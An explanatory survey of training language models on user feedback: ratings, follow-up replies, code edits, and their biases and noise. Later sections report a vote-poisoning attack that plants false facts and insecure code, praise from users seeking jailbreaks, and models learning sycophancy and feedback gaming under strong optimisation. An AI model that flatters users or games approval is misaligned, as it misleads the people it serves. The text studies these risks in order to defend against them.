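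| System | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| eBay's logged translations | Not reported | 65.33% |
| Imitating logged translations | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Imitation with rewards for query words | 34.52 | 68.12% |

Most of the improvement again came from imitation. Rewarding query words added 0.13 to BLEU, a small but statistically significant gain. It added almost five percentage points to query recall, which took the new system past the one it was copying. Some improvement in query recall was to be expected, because the reward measured it. The study didn't test whether shoppers found products more easily.

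The method still needed imitation. The reward credits only query words, so the easiest way to maximise it is to output just "candado bicicleta", which omits the rest of the title, including the fact that the lock has an alarm. The supervised part of the training prevents this by also making the other words of the logged translation more likely.

The trained system learned to call a drill a "taladro" and make-up brushes "brochas", as shoppers do. But it translated make-up foundation as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation, and left the word "women" out of a title about shoe boxes. Shoppers' queries for those titles didn't include words for "foundation" or "women", so the reward couldn't guide their translation.

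### How few users vote

The eBay stars came only from visitors who chose to rate. On chat systems, such users are a small minority.

| System | Reaction | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot, 2025 | Heart | 0.1% of messages |
| Tencent's assistant, 2026 | Dislike | 0.16% of conversations |
| Google's internal coding assistant, 2025 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
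| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | About 4.5% of messages, 19% of conversations |

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in about 40,000 conversations from Tencent users. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers over nine weeks. Both samples may overstate how often ordinary users react, because the Tencent users had volunteered their logs and the Google developers had each made more than ten requests. The rate for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, is probably higher because its visitors knew they were taking part in research.

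The low rates are unsurprising because, as Hong and colleagues point out, pressing a button does little to help users finish their task. On a large service, a random 0.1% of users would still be an excellent sample, but Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that ratings are "missing not at random", meaning that whether a rating exists depends on the quality it is supposed to measure. They expect most votes to come from people for whom something went wrong. The eBay log, with its many five-star titles, suggests that ratings can also skew positive.

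### When only the delighted and the angry vote

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 delight the user, 8,000 are adequate and 1,000 make the user angry. Delighted users vote 2% of the time, angry users vote 6% of the time, and the rest never vote. The developer receives 20 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 25%, although 90% of the answers were at least adequate.

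The developer then tries a bolder version. It delights 2,000 users and angers 1,500, so the share of adequate or better answers falls to 85%. Whether the votes show this decline depends on how the developer treats silence:

| Treatment of silence | Old version | New version | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and use the share of votes that are positive | 25% | 31% | New |
| Count it as a failure to earn a thumbs-up | 0.2% | 0.4% | New |
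| Count it as zero, between +1 and −1 | −40 in total | −50 in total | Old |

The last method gets the right answer here only by luck. If delighted users voted 4% of the time instead of 2%, the totals would be −20 and −10, and the new version would again score higher.

A developer who knew the voting rates could correct for them. If angry users vote 6% of the time, 60 thumbs-down would mean 1,000 angry users, and 90 would mean 1,500. But the developer can't work out the rates from the votes, since 60 thumbs-down could also come from 3,000 angry users who vote 2% of the time.

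Morandi and Viswanathan found this problem in a simulation that used GPT-4's scores as the true quality. A simple average of the votes was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections that used no outside knowledge of the voting rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points, while one that used approximate rates was wrong by 4 to 13. They say that developers can estimate these rates from the feedback itself. That seems too optimistic, because the number of thumbs-down depends on both how many users are angry and how likely they are to vote. A safer approach is to have annotators judge a random sample of the answers that nobody rated.

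### What the silent majority saw

The BlenderBot 3 data let us compare users' ratings with crowdworkers' judgments. Meta opened the chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Xu, Ju and colleagues later had crowdworkers judge samples of the messages, with three people voting on each (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

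| User's reaction | Messages | Share crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers preferred the messages that users liked, so the reactions have some validity. But a thumbs-up is weak evidence of quality, because liked messages were only seven percentage points more likely to be good than unrated ones. A thumbs-down is more informative. Crowdworkers considered about half of the disliked messages bad, compared with 17.5% of the unrated ones.

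Only 48% of users' votes were positive, while crowdworkers judged 83% of the chatbot's messages good. Based on the table, about 68% of the messages users voted on were good, if the crowdworkers' verdicts hold for all of them. About 15 points of the 35-point gap therefore arise because users voted on worse messages than average, and the other 20 because users and crowdworkers disagreed about the same kinds of message. The crowdworkers aren't necessarily right in those cases, as they didn't know what the user had wanted. Morandi and Viswanathan mention a larger gap at another company, 34% against 83%, but they cite only their own earlier filing.

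These data also show the risk of treating a lack of feedback as disapproval. Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart from Meta's users as zero, though most of those replies were presumably fine. A reward model can still work with such labels, because it only has to learn which replies are more likely to get hearts. But the labels do harm when users don't give hearts to a certain kind of good reply. The resulting reward model penalised justified refusals of dangerous requests. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to offset the error.

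Another option is to infer feedback from users' behaviour when they don't rate an answer. In the same 40,000 conversations that contained 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones, and 756 cases of skimming, where a user replied too quickly to have read the answer. They counted an answer as skimmed if the user replied within 30 seconds and took less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, so the limit for a 100-character answer was 15 seconds.

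Inferring dislike from skimming produces far more data than counting votes, but the developers set the thresholds using cases where users skimmed a response just before explicitly disliking it. The rule is therefore based on people who vote. Most users don't vote, and they may skim for other reasons, such as having found what they needed in the first line.

### Careless and malicious raters

Some users rate carelessly, and a few try to teach the system bad behaviour. BlenderBot 3 attracted plenty of abuse, and its safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages in 26% of conversations. In those conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the liked messages good, compared with 76.6% of the unrated ones and 35.6% of those that users had marked as off topic. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback was genuine even when the conversation was hostile.

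Deliberately false ratings could still do great damage. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* by training a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from about 200 labelled examples. Half of the simulated users were honest. The others were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, careless users who labelled 80% of messages at random, or "gaslighters", who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

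To find bad labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and looked for labels in the rest that differed from the models' predictions. They could then remove the suspicious labels, all labels from users with too many suspicious ones, or both.

| Labels removed | Error, honest users only | Error, half trolls | Error, half careless | Error, half gaslighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
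| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Every bad label (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Careless users did about half as much damage as trolls, because random labels are right half the time. Combining the two filters worked best against trolls, since someone who gives one false label will probably give more. But every removal method made matters worse with gaslighters. The models had seen no correctly labelled messages of the kind gaslighters submitted, so they had no basis for identifying those labels as false. The same weakness could lead a filter to remove honest users with unusual knowledge, because their labels also conflict with what the models learned from everyone else.

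Removing suspicious users helped less with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 of these reactions to BlenderBot 3, and removing suspicious users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered ratings raised that to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test data, which favours the model trained on their labels.

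Training a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not significantly improve it. Training a reward model first and using it to label the unrated messages as well worked better. The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. Its reward model also used crowdworkers' labels and safety data, so this comparison doesn't show how much users' feedback contributed.

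*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a single user with no special access could change a model for everyone, using only prompts and votes. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a harmful output, then upvotes that output when it appears. The attack planted invented facts and false financial news in the model, and made it more likely to write insecure code. An attacker can choose a subject on which no honest user has voted, so there may be no votes to contradict the false ones.

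### What makes behaviour good evidence

Behaviour is more likely to be a valid measure of quality when the user has a goal that the output can help or hinder. The eBay shopper wanted a bicycle lock and had already named it in their own words, whereas someone who leaves a heart to say goodbye to a chatbot may have no task in mind.

User behaviour is also a more useful signal when careless or misleading actions have consequences for the user. A shopper who types a misleading query gets useless results, and a programmer who accepts a bad code suggestion in Cursor ends up with bad code. A careless star rating has no consequences for the person who leaves it.

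A behaviour used to measure quality should have few causes other than the quality of the output. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* suggests treating copied or shared text as approval and edits as criticism, since collecting these signals doesn't interrupt the user. But Hong and colleagues note that people also share answers to complain about them. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be frustrated because they don't understand a correct answer or are under stress.

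Researchers can test for some of these other causes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines whether users' negative feedback stems from their own badly written prompts or from the model's refusals. Researchers also commonly check whether a signal predicts something the company cares about. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted which users would still be active in their second week. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is modest evidence that these signals measure quality, because people who enjoy chatbots may give more hearts and return more often regardless of how good the answers are.

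Stricter filtering leaves less data, though what remains can still be enough. eBay's filters discarded 85% of the recorded clicks, but the remaining examples still outnumbered the rated titles by more than two to one.

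## Learning from what users write next

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for black running shoes in size 9 for under $100, and it answers, "The Ridge Runner in black, size 8, costs $85." If the user presses thumbs-down, training penalises every word of that answer, including the colour and the price, which were right. But the user is more likely to write "I said size 9." That reply identifies "8" as the mistake, supplies the correction, and shows that the assistant already had the right information.

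Users write such replies often. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| User message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
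| The same request again, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

This kind of feedback is therefore hundreds of times more common than hearts on Meta's chatbot. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback, probably in part because users who got what they wanted had already left.

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, although the user may not have thought of labels until the plot appeared. Its annotators found feedback in 30 of 34 users' second messages in a small WildChat sample. Jin and colleagues classified only about 38% of all follow-up messages as feedback of any kind.

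### Turning replies into labels

The simplest way to use a user's reply is to turn it into a label. A language model reads the conversation and classifies each user message as approval, disapproval or neither. The developer attaches that label to the preceding answer, then either trains on the labelled answers with a method such as KTO or fits a reward model to them.

Hancock and colleagues built an early version, the "self-feeding chatbot", in 2019. It estimated from each reply how satisfied the user was. If the conversation seemed to be going well, the user's own messages became new examples for the chatbot to imitate. If not, the chatbot asked what it should have said, and the developers trained it on the answer. That answer was close to a reference output, but asking for it interrupted the user.

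In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend avoided interrupting users by having a language model search existing conversations for feedback. They distinguished praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying only that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. They then trained a model to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints.

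Detecting this feedback automatically is difficult. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested the 2024 study's instructions with GPT-4o-mini on fully annotated conversations. The model found only 27% of the feedback, and 76% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised the first figure to 36% but lowered the second to 61%. Human annotators agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.70), so the task is feasible for a careful reader.

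A model can learn the wrong behavior even from correctly labeled feedback. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models, the requests that drew praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. A model trained to repeat praised answers would learn to comply with such requests. In WildChat, where people mostly asked for help with everyday tasks, the praised requests were of higher quality than average, although they too were slightly more toxic. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that training on such praise and complaints can make a model worse.

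Later projects have extracted more than a yes or no. WildFeedback (Shi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that contain signs of dissatisfaction, corrections or requests for revision, and builds preference pairs from them. WildReward (Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model trained to predict several levels of satisfaction. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give the formula for its score:

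score = 1 + Σ σ(ℓₖ)

σ(ℓₖ) can be read as the probability that the user's satisfaction is above level k. On a scale with four levels, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 would give a score of 2.8. The score distinguishes mild annoyance from anger, but it is still a single number for the whole answer, so it doesn't record that the shoes were the wrong size.

### Rewriting the failed answer

A developer can keep the content of the reply by using it to produce a better answer. Jin and colleagues did this in four steps:

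1. They took the messages in which users tried again with feedback.
2. They gave a language model the conversation, including the failed answer and the reply, and asked it to revise the answer.
3. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the failed answer, then applied a second filter for overall quality.
4. They trained the model with DPO to prefer the revision, given only the conversation up to the original request and a summary of the user's past preferences.

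If r is again the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an answer, the last step maximises

log σ(β × (r_revised − r_failed))

When the revised answer about the shoes only changes "8" to "9", the shared words largely cancel and training concentrates on the size. However, Li and colleagues point out that models tend to change too much when they revise. A revision that corrects the size may also be longer or more formal, and training can't distinguish those changes from the one the user asked for.

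Jin and colleagues also ran a control in which the model wrote a new answer without seeing the failed one or the user's reply. The first results column below gives the share of answers that OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, rated above ChatGPT's originals in light of the user's history. The other two columns give scores on standard tests judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
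|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, written without the reply | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers revised in light of the reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The full method improved all three scores substantially, but most of the improvement didn't depend on users' replies. These accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on users' requests, and only about 4% of the gain on each standard test. Filtering mattered more. In a separate comparison, training on revisions raised the score on users' requests by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without. Much of what the model learned may therefore have come from the reward model that chose the examples.

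The replies may also have had less effect than they would in a real product. Users were replying to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs. A complaint about a mistake might therefore follow a Llama answer that didn't contain it.

A second experiment used mathematics problems. Simulated users pointed out where a solution went wrong, with messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the correct step. Training on 10,000 such conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This suggests that telling a model where its error is helps even without a correction. But the locations came from human annotators who had checked every step, and few users would do that.

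### Letting the user do the rewriting

In some products, users have to finish the task even when the system's output is poor. A programmer who gets a poor code suggestion will edit it or write something else. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains a code-completion model on these revisions.

When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor and then tracks what appears between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is in the gap as the finished version. A language model cuts this down to the piece the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and a further check removes invalid code, passwords and malicious patterns. The remaining code becomes a reference output for ordinary supervised training, with the code before and after the gap as the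 input.

The company reports that programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% after five months of improving it. Among users outside the company, the rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The main experiments used 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the 2.7 million completion requests the service handled each day.

As with Cursor's figures, the acceptance rate probably overstates the benefit. The rate rose by 39% in relative terms, but the assistant's share of all code written rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the new model had made as many suggestions as the old one, and of the same length, that share should have reached at least 43%. The new model therefore probably made fewer or shorter suggestions. Dong and colleagues trained it to sometimes make no suggestion, using about one empty example for every ten others.

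Finished code isn't always good, either. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer may settle for a quick workaround, which the model would then learn to suggest. The method also needs a user who produces a finished version, whereas the shoe buyer only complains and leaves the assistant to write a better answer.

### Comparing each word with and without the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the reply without producing a new answer at all. Their method, called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), relies on a language model's ability to make sense of a complaint that it can see. The procedure is as follows:

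1. Take a conversation x, the answer the user received, and the user's reply.
2. Calculate the probability the model gives to each word of that answer, given x and the words before it.
3. Add the reply to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. Calculate the same probabilities again.
4. Train the model, without the reply in its prompt, to move towards the probabilities it had with the reply.

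The signal for a word w is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

A(w) = log P(w | x, reply, earlier words) − log P(w | x, earlier words)

A negative value means that the word looks worse in light of the reply. The full objective applies this comparison to every word the model could have chosen. At each position, training reduces

Σ P(w | x, earlier words) × log [P(w | x, earlier words) / P(w | x, reply, earlier words)]

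This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training treats the probabilities computed with the reply as a fixed target.

Suppose the model is choosing the shoe size and considers only three:

| Size | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | A | Average update to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −2.53 | −0.69 |
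| 9 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.12 |

Training makes "9" more likely, although the user never saw an answer containing it. A thumbs-down on "8" would have made both "9" and "10" more likely, because it doesn't show which is right. The words "black" and "$85" would have nearly the same probability with and without the reply, so training would hardly change their probabilities. The method therefore solves much of the credit assignment problem without a critic or extra samples.

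In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a version that needs less compute because it calculates the update only from the word in the answer. If that word is "8", the update in the example is (−1.26, 1.01, 0.25), which also raises "10" slightly. These errors average out over many samples when the model being trained wrote the answers.

They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, A for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. One assumption is that, given the user's reply, the model statistically infers which answer the reply probably followed. This inference alone would reward mistakes, because a reply such as "I said size 9" usually follows an answer with the wrong size. The actual prompt avoids this by asking for a good answer, so the proof does little to explain why the method works.

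### What self-distillation improved

The main experiment used 14,000 WildFeedback conversations containing about 50,000 replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in them, not the models being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't correct for this with importance weighting because they didn't have the original models' probabilities. They trained on the logged answers without correction and acknowledge that this biases the update.

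In the results below, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval checks whether the model follows precise instructions. The Arena-Hard column covers mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Training conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
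| Qwen3-8B | WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |

Most of these changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is six more prompts. The smaller model's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval is much larger, but that model scored lower on mathematics and coding. Two other models, both versions of Olmo3-7B, improved by about one point on AlpacaEval and by less on IFEval.

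The gains don't come from imitating the logged answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The drop is unsurprising, since some of the answers came from a weaker model and users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

The method had a stronger effect when a model adapted to one user. A simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners replied to each of Qwen3-4B's summaries. After 50 replies, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's over 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted to the new taste. But the same language model played both the user and the judge, and describing the user's taste in the prompt worked about as well as the training.

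### Why researchers disagree about noise

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* casts doubt on how much users' replies contribute to training. It used a stronger model to answer requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or with the failed answer and the complaint as input, and then trained on the new answers. Using the content of complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer, more complex questions from real users.

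Poor requests may be part of the reason. Requests that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not in WildChat. If someone asks only for "running shoes" and then complains that the pair isn't waterproof, the complaint shows what that person wanted, but not that the answer was bad for the request they wrote. Training on the revised answer would teach the model to offer waterproof shoes to everyone who asks for running shoes. Refusals, another possible cause of complaints, made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether or not users complained.

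The study also scored the answers to LMSYS requests with a reward model. When the reward model's input included the complaint, the answer written using the complaint scored higher than the one written from scratch in 48% of cases, so the two were about equal. When the input left out the complaint, the figure fell to 19%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results reveal a fault in the judges. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise each answer with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, and the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. But a judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaints preferred the ones made without them.

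Even when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, with ties counted as errors. In the planted-error experiment, the larger model identified the smaller model's corrected answer 88% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time on problems it couldn't. A judge may therefore overlook a correction because it doesn't detect the original error.

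The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these percentages make it seem. A language model judged whether each revision fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also evaluated the revisions rather than models trained on them.

The two studies are compatible. A complaint often helps a model please the person who wrote it, but a judge who sees only the request has no reason to favour the same changes. Sometimes the judge has missed a real error, and sometimes the user has added a personal wish that the judge is right to ignore. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to keep only comments that would apply to anyone who sent the same request, and it discarded just over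 half of the feedback.

### Separating corrections from preferences

Discarding every personal wish wastes information, because some wishes are worth acting on in the right circumstances. Li and colleagues' method, called SLIFT, sorts the parts of each reply by how widely they should apply. It first splits the reply into separate points, then compares each with the original request:

| Type | Test | Example after a request for size 9 shoes |
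|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every fully correct answer must satisfy it | "I said size 9" |
| Spec | A correct answer may satisfy it but doesn't have to | "I'd like a wide fit" |
| Null | It conflicts with the request, is unclear or concerns something else | "Now write me a poem" |

Training then treats each type differently. The model learns from fixes through self-distillation, in which it is shown only the fixes and penalised for drifting from its original behaviour. For optional points, a second component learns to decide, given a request and a finished answer, whether to keep the answer or suggest a change. Null points have no effect on training.

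Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with the other methods on MemoryBench, a test in which a language model simulates the users' feedback:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitating revised answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Preferring revised answers to the originals (DPO) | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation from whole replies (SDPO) | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
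| SLIFT, fixes and optional points | 55.9 | 53.2 |

The comparison may overstate SLIFT's advantage. Li and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 25 times higher for the two methods based on revised answers than for SLIFT, and for SDPO they used a tenth of SLIFT's rate. They also didn't filter the revised answers with reward models, a step Jin and colleagues found essential. The variations on SLIFT are more informative. Ministral's score fell from 53.2 to 50.7 when Li and colleagues sorted the points without looking at the original request, and to 51.1 when they treated optional points as fixes.

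The benefit was smaller with real feedback. After training on 15,000 examples from WildChat users, Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. One reason is that real users give less useful feedback than simulated ones. As classified by a language model, 97% of the simulated tasks had feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable, compared with 50% of the real ones.

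The second component also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained it only on examples that needed a change, the IFEval score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, below the 65.9 that the model had scored before any training. The full version changed fewer than one in five answers on every test.

### Sarcasm, changed requests and mistaken users

Some replies give a misleading impression of the answer. The table below shows how each method should handle three such replies, based on reasoning rather than measurements.

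| Reply | Labels | Rewriting and self-distillation | SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, size 8, exactly what I asked for", when the request was for size 9 | Reward the mistake if the classifier takes this as praise | Correct the size only if the model recognises the sarcasm | Same risk, but may discard the reply as unclear |
| "Actually, make it size 10", after a correct answer in size 9 | May penalise a correct answer | Teach the model to offer size 10 to someone who asks for 9 | Should discard the reply because it conflicts with the request |
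| "I said size 9", when the request was for size 8 | Penalise a correct answer | Depend on whether the model believes the user or the record | Should discard the reply because it conflicts with the request |

Sarcasm is a particular problem for labels because sincere praise is rare. Suppose that, as in WildChat, 125 of every 10,000 messages are praise and 2,650 contain feedback on a failed answer. If the classifier mistakes 2% of those 2,650 for praise, it adds 53 false examples, and about 30% of the messages labeled as praise would be about failed answers. In the shoe example, a model can detect the sarcasm by comparing the reply with the request. Polite thanks for a failed answer are harder to detect because the user may mean them sincerely.

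A complete change of subject does little harm to self-distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?". The second message is unrelated to the email, so the probabilities of the email's words stay almost the same and the model learns almost nothing.

A small change to the request is more dangerous because it is related to the answer. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick". They present this as a success because the model will write more formal work emails in future. That is useful if the model serves only this user and they always want formal emails. But the model learns the wrong lesson if the user just wanted to see an alternative, or if it also serves people who like informal emails.

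When the user is mistaken, the result depends on what the model can check. If the log shows that the user asked for size 8, a model can detect that the user has misremembered. SLIFT's instructions help by stating that a later demand isn't evidence that the original request required it. False claims about the world are harder to check. If the model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney," a label would count the correct answer as a failure. Jin and colleagues' filter would catch a revision that changes the answer to Sydney only if the reward model scored it below the original, and SLIFT would discard the user's claim only if the model identified it as false.

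With self-distillation, training changes little if the model still gives "Canberra" a high probability after reading the objection. But if the objection raises the probability of "Sydney", training can make the model more likely to give that wrong answer even in conversations without the objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt as a safeguard.

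## How models learn to win approval instead of doing the work

A user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees. If enough users do this, training teaches the model to agree. This is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users in a way that sacrifices accuracy or the users' own interests. Sycophancy is one form of feedback gaming, which means raising the measured reaction without doing what it was meant to measure. A model can also game feedback without flattering anyone, for example by avoiding tasks it would probably score poorly on.

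The term "feedback gaming" comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which a system changes what people want. A model that games feedback only exploits the gap between what people reward and what is good for them. It doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

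### The argument and its premises

The argument that training on approval leads to feedback gaming has four premises:

1. Training makes outputs that earn approval more likely, whatever the reason for the approval.
2. Some outputs earn approval without serving the user.
3. The model sometimes produces such outputs, and may be able to recognise which users will approve of them.
4. Training is strong enough to turn these occasional outputs into a habit.

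The first premise follows from the score-function gradient, which contains the user's reaction but not the reason for it. The second describes the output-dependent errors discussed earlier. The last three premises are claims about particular users, models and training runs, so they may hold for some products but not others.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. A common objective is

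average reward − (1/s) × D(P_new, P_start)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting one, and s is the strength of the optimisation. A larger s makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective is

P_new(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × e^(s × r(x, y)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. For a given request, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if the average of e^(s × r) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When s is small, this is the same as comparing their average rewards. When s is large, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards that a few rare answers can decide the result.

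Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model corrects it 80% of the time, which earns a reward of 1. It agrees plainly 19% of the time, which earns 0, and agrees with lavish praise 1% of the time, which earns 3. Answers that agree earn 0.15 on average, so the reward seems to favour correction.

| Strength of optimisation (s) | Average reward | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
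|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.66 | 83% |

This is over-optimisation, or continuing to raise an imperfect reward after the outcome it is meant to measure has started to get worse. Mild optimisation makes the model more accurate because correction gets a higher reward than plain agreement. Lavish praise gets a higher reward than either, so the model becomes much less accurate under strong optimisation. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

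The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave lavish praise only once in a million answers, a strength of 3 would leave agreement at about 1%, and raising it to 60% would take a strength of about 7. These figures assume that training finds the best policy, but real training can reinforce only the answers it samples. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model answers factual questions with high confidence whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify.

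### How often rewards favour agreement

To test the second premise, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistake, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

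They then tested the effect of optimising for the reward by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the other prompts. Over the whole set of prompts, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

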